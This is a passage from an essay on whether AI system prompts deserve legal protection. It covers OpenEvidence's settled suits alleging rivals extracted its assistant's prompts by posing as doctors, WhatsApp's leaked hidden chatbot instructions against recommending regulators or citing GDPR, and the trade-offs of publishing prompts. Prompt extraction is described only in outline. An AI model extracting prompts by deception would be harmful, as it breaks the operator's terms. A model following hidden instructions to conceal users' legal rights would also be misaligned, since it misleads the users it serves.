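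OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of breaking its terms of service to get information from its assistant. In a letter filed on October 31, 2025, OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court that the two companies had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The settlement terms were not available at the time.

The Doximity suit lasted longest. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to question the assistant. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, Doximity asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". In November two rivals accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation". *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on October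 20, 2026 that the companies had settled their competing claims.

A settlement doesn't show who was right, since a company may settle a strong case to save time and legal fees. A ruling on Doximity's motion to dismiss wouldn't have established the facts either, because the court would have assumed OpenEvidence's allegations were true. The way these suits ended therefore does little to help other operators predict whether a court would protect their prompts.

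### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

An accidental disclosure in the same week as the Doximity settlement showed why users may want to see what operators hide. The code of WhatsApp's help pages contained instructions for its support chatbot that browsers didn't display. One instruction was not to recommend that users contact a data protection authority or any other regulator.

The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) reports that this affected people who had lost their phone or number. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from inside the app on their main phone, so these people have to wait for WhatsApp to delete it. That takes 30 days after deactivation, or generally 120 days (365 in the United States) if the account is merely inactive. Another hidden note gave waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for anyone who no longer had their number.

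WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that users have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another such authority. That right comes from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Yet a further note instructed the chatbot not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR to users who mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if those users brought the laws up.

Redact, a company that makes software for deleting personal data from online services, learned all this without having to trick the chatbot. It noticed the first notes on October 8, then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were routine, such as notes that sent a question to the right page. At least one protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest entering a false age.

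WhatsApp removed the text by October 18. It told WIRED that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. WhatsApp's statement confirms that the instructions were real, a confirmation most extractions lack. The bug explains how the text became visible, but not why somebody wrote it.

Redact read the chatbot's instructions but not its answers, so it is unknown whether the chatbot ever followed the instructions. Some of them may also have an innocent explanation. A company might sensibly keep a chatbot from interpreting the law because it could mislead somebody in a dispute. That explanation is less convincing for the ban on recommending a regulator, since the chatbot could have repeated the sentence in the privacy policy.

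### Secrecy and publication

Some companies publish their system prompts voluntarily, and Pathway Medical cited Anthropic's public page of them as evidence that a system prompt isn't automatically a trade secret. That is correct, but it doesn't help much against a company that chose to keep its prompts secret, because one company's prompts don't become public when another company publishes its own.

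Anthropic, xAI and Google have all published prompts or the code containing them, but they also train their own models. A competitor who copies the prompt of Claude or Grok still doesn't have the model, so these companies lose little by publishing. A small firm that rents a model and has put most of its work into the prompt has much more to lose, but its prompt is hard to keep secret. Publishing the prompt would end any trade secret in the text, although copyright might still protect the wording.

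Publication would also show attackers any internal safety rules, like those in some of the prompts that Yang and colleagues extracted. An operator might have to explain harmless instructions that look bad out of context.

In return, users can find out how a chatbot has been told to treat them. A doctor who relies on a medical chatbot has good reason to ask whether its instructions favour certain journals or treatments. Companies may also write better instructions if they expect them to be published, since an employee would probably hesitate to tell a chatbot not to mention regulators if customers were going to read that instruction.

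An operator could publish some instructions and keep others secret. The pharmacy could announce that Fern sends questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, since parents would want to know this and few rivals would bother to copy it. It could keep the refund limit secret, because a customer who knew it might split a large claim into several small ones. A reasonable rule would require operators to publish instructions that restrict what users can learn about their rights or safety, and let them decide about the rest.

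Users would still need a way to check what they were told. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool instructions, according to Willison. WhatsApp's notes were in its help pages, so a published system prompt might not have included them. Outsiders can compare a published prompt with the one in use only by extracting the one in use, as Zhang and colleagues did with Claude 3. If courts treated every extraction as theft or computer fraud, they would protect companies from copiers but also make it risky for anyone else to check whether a published prompt is the real one.
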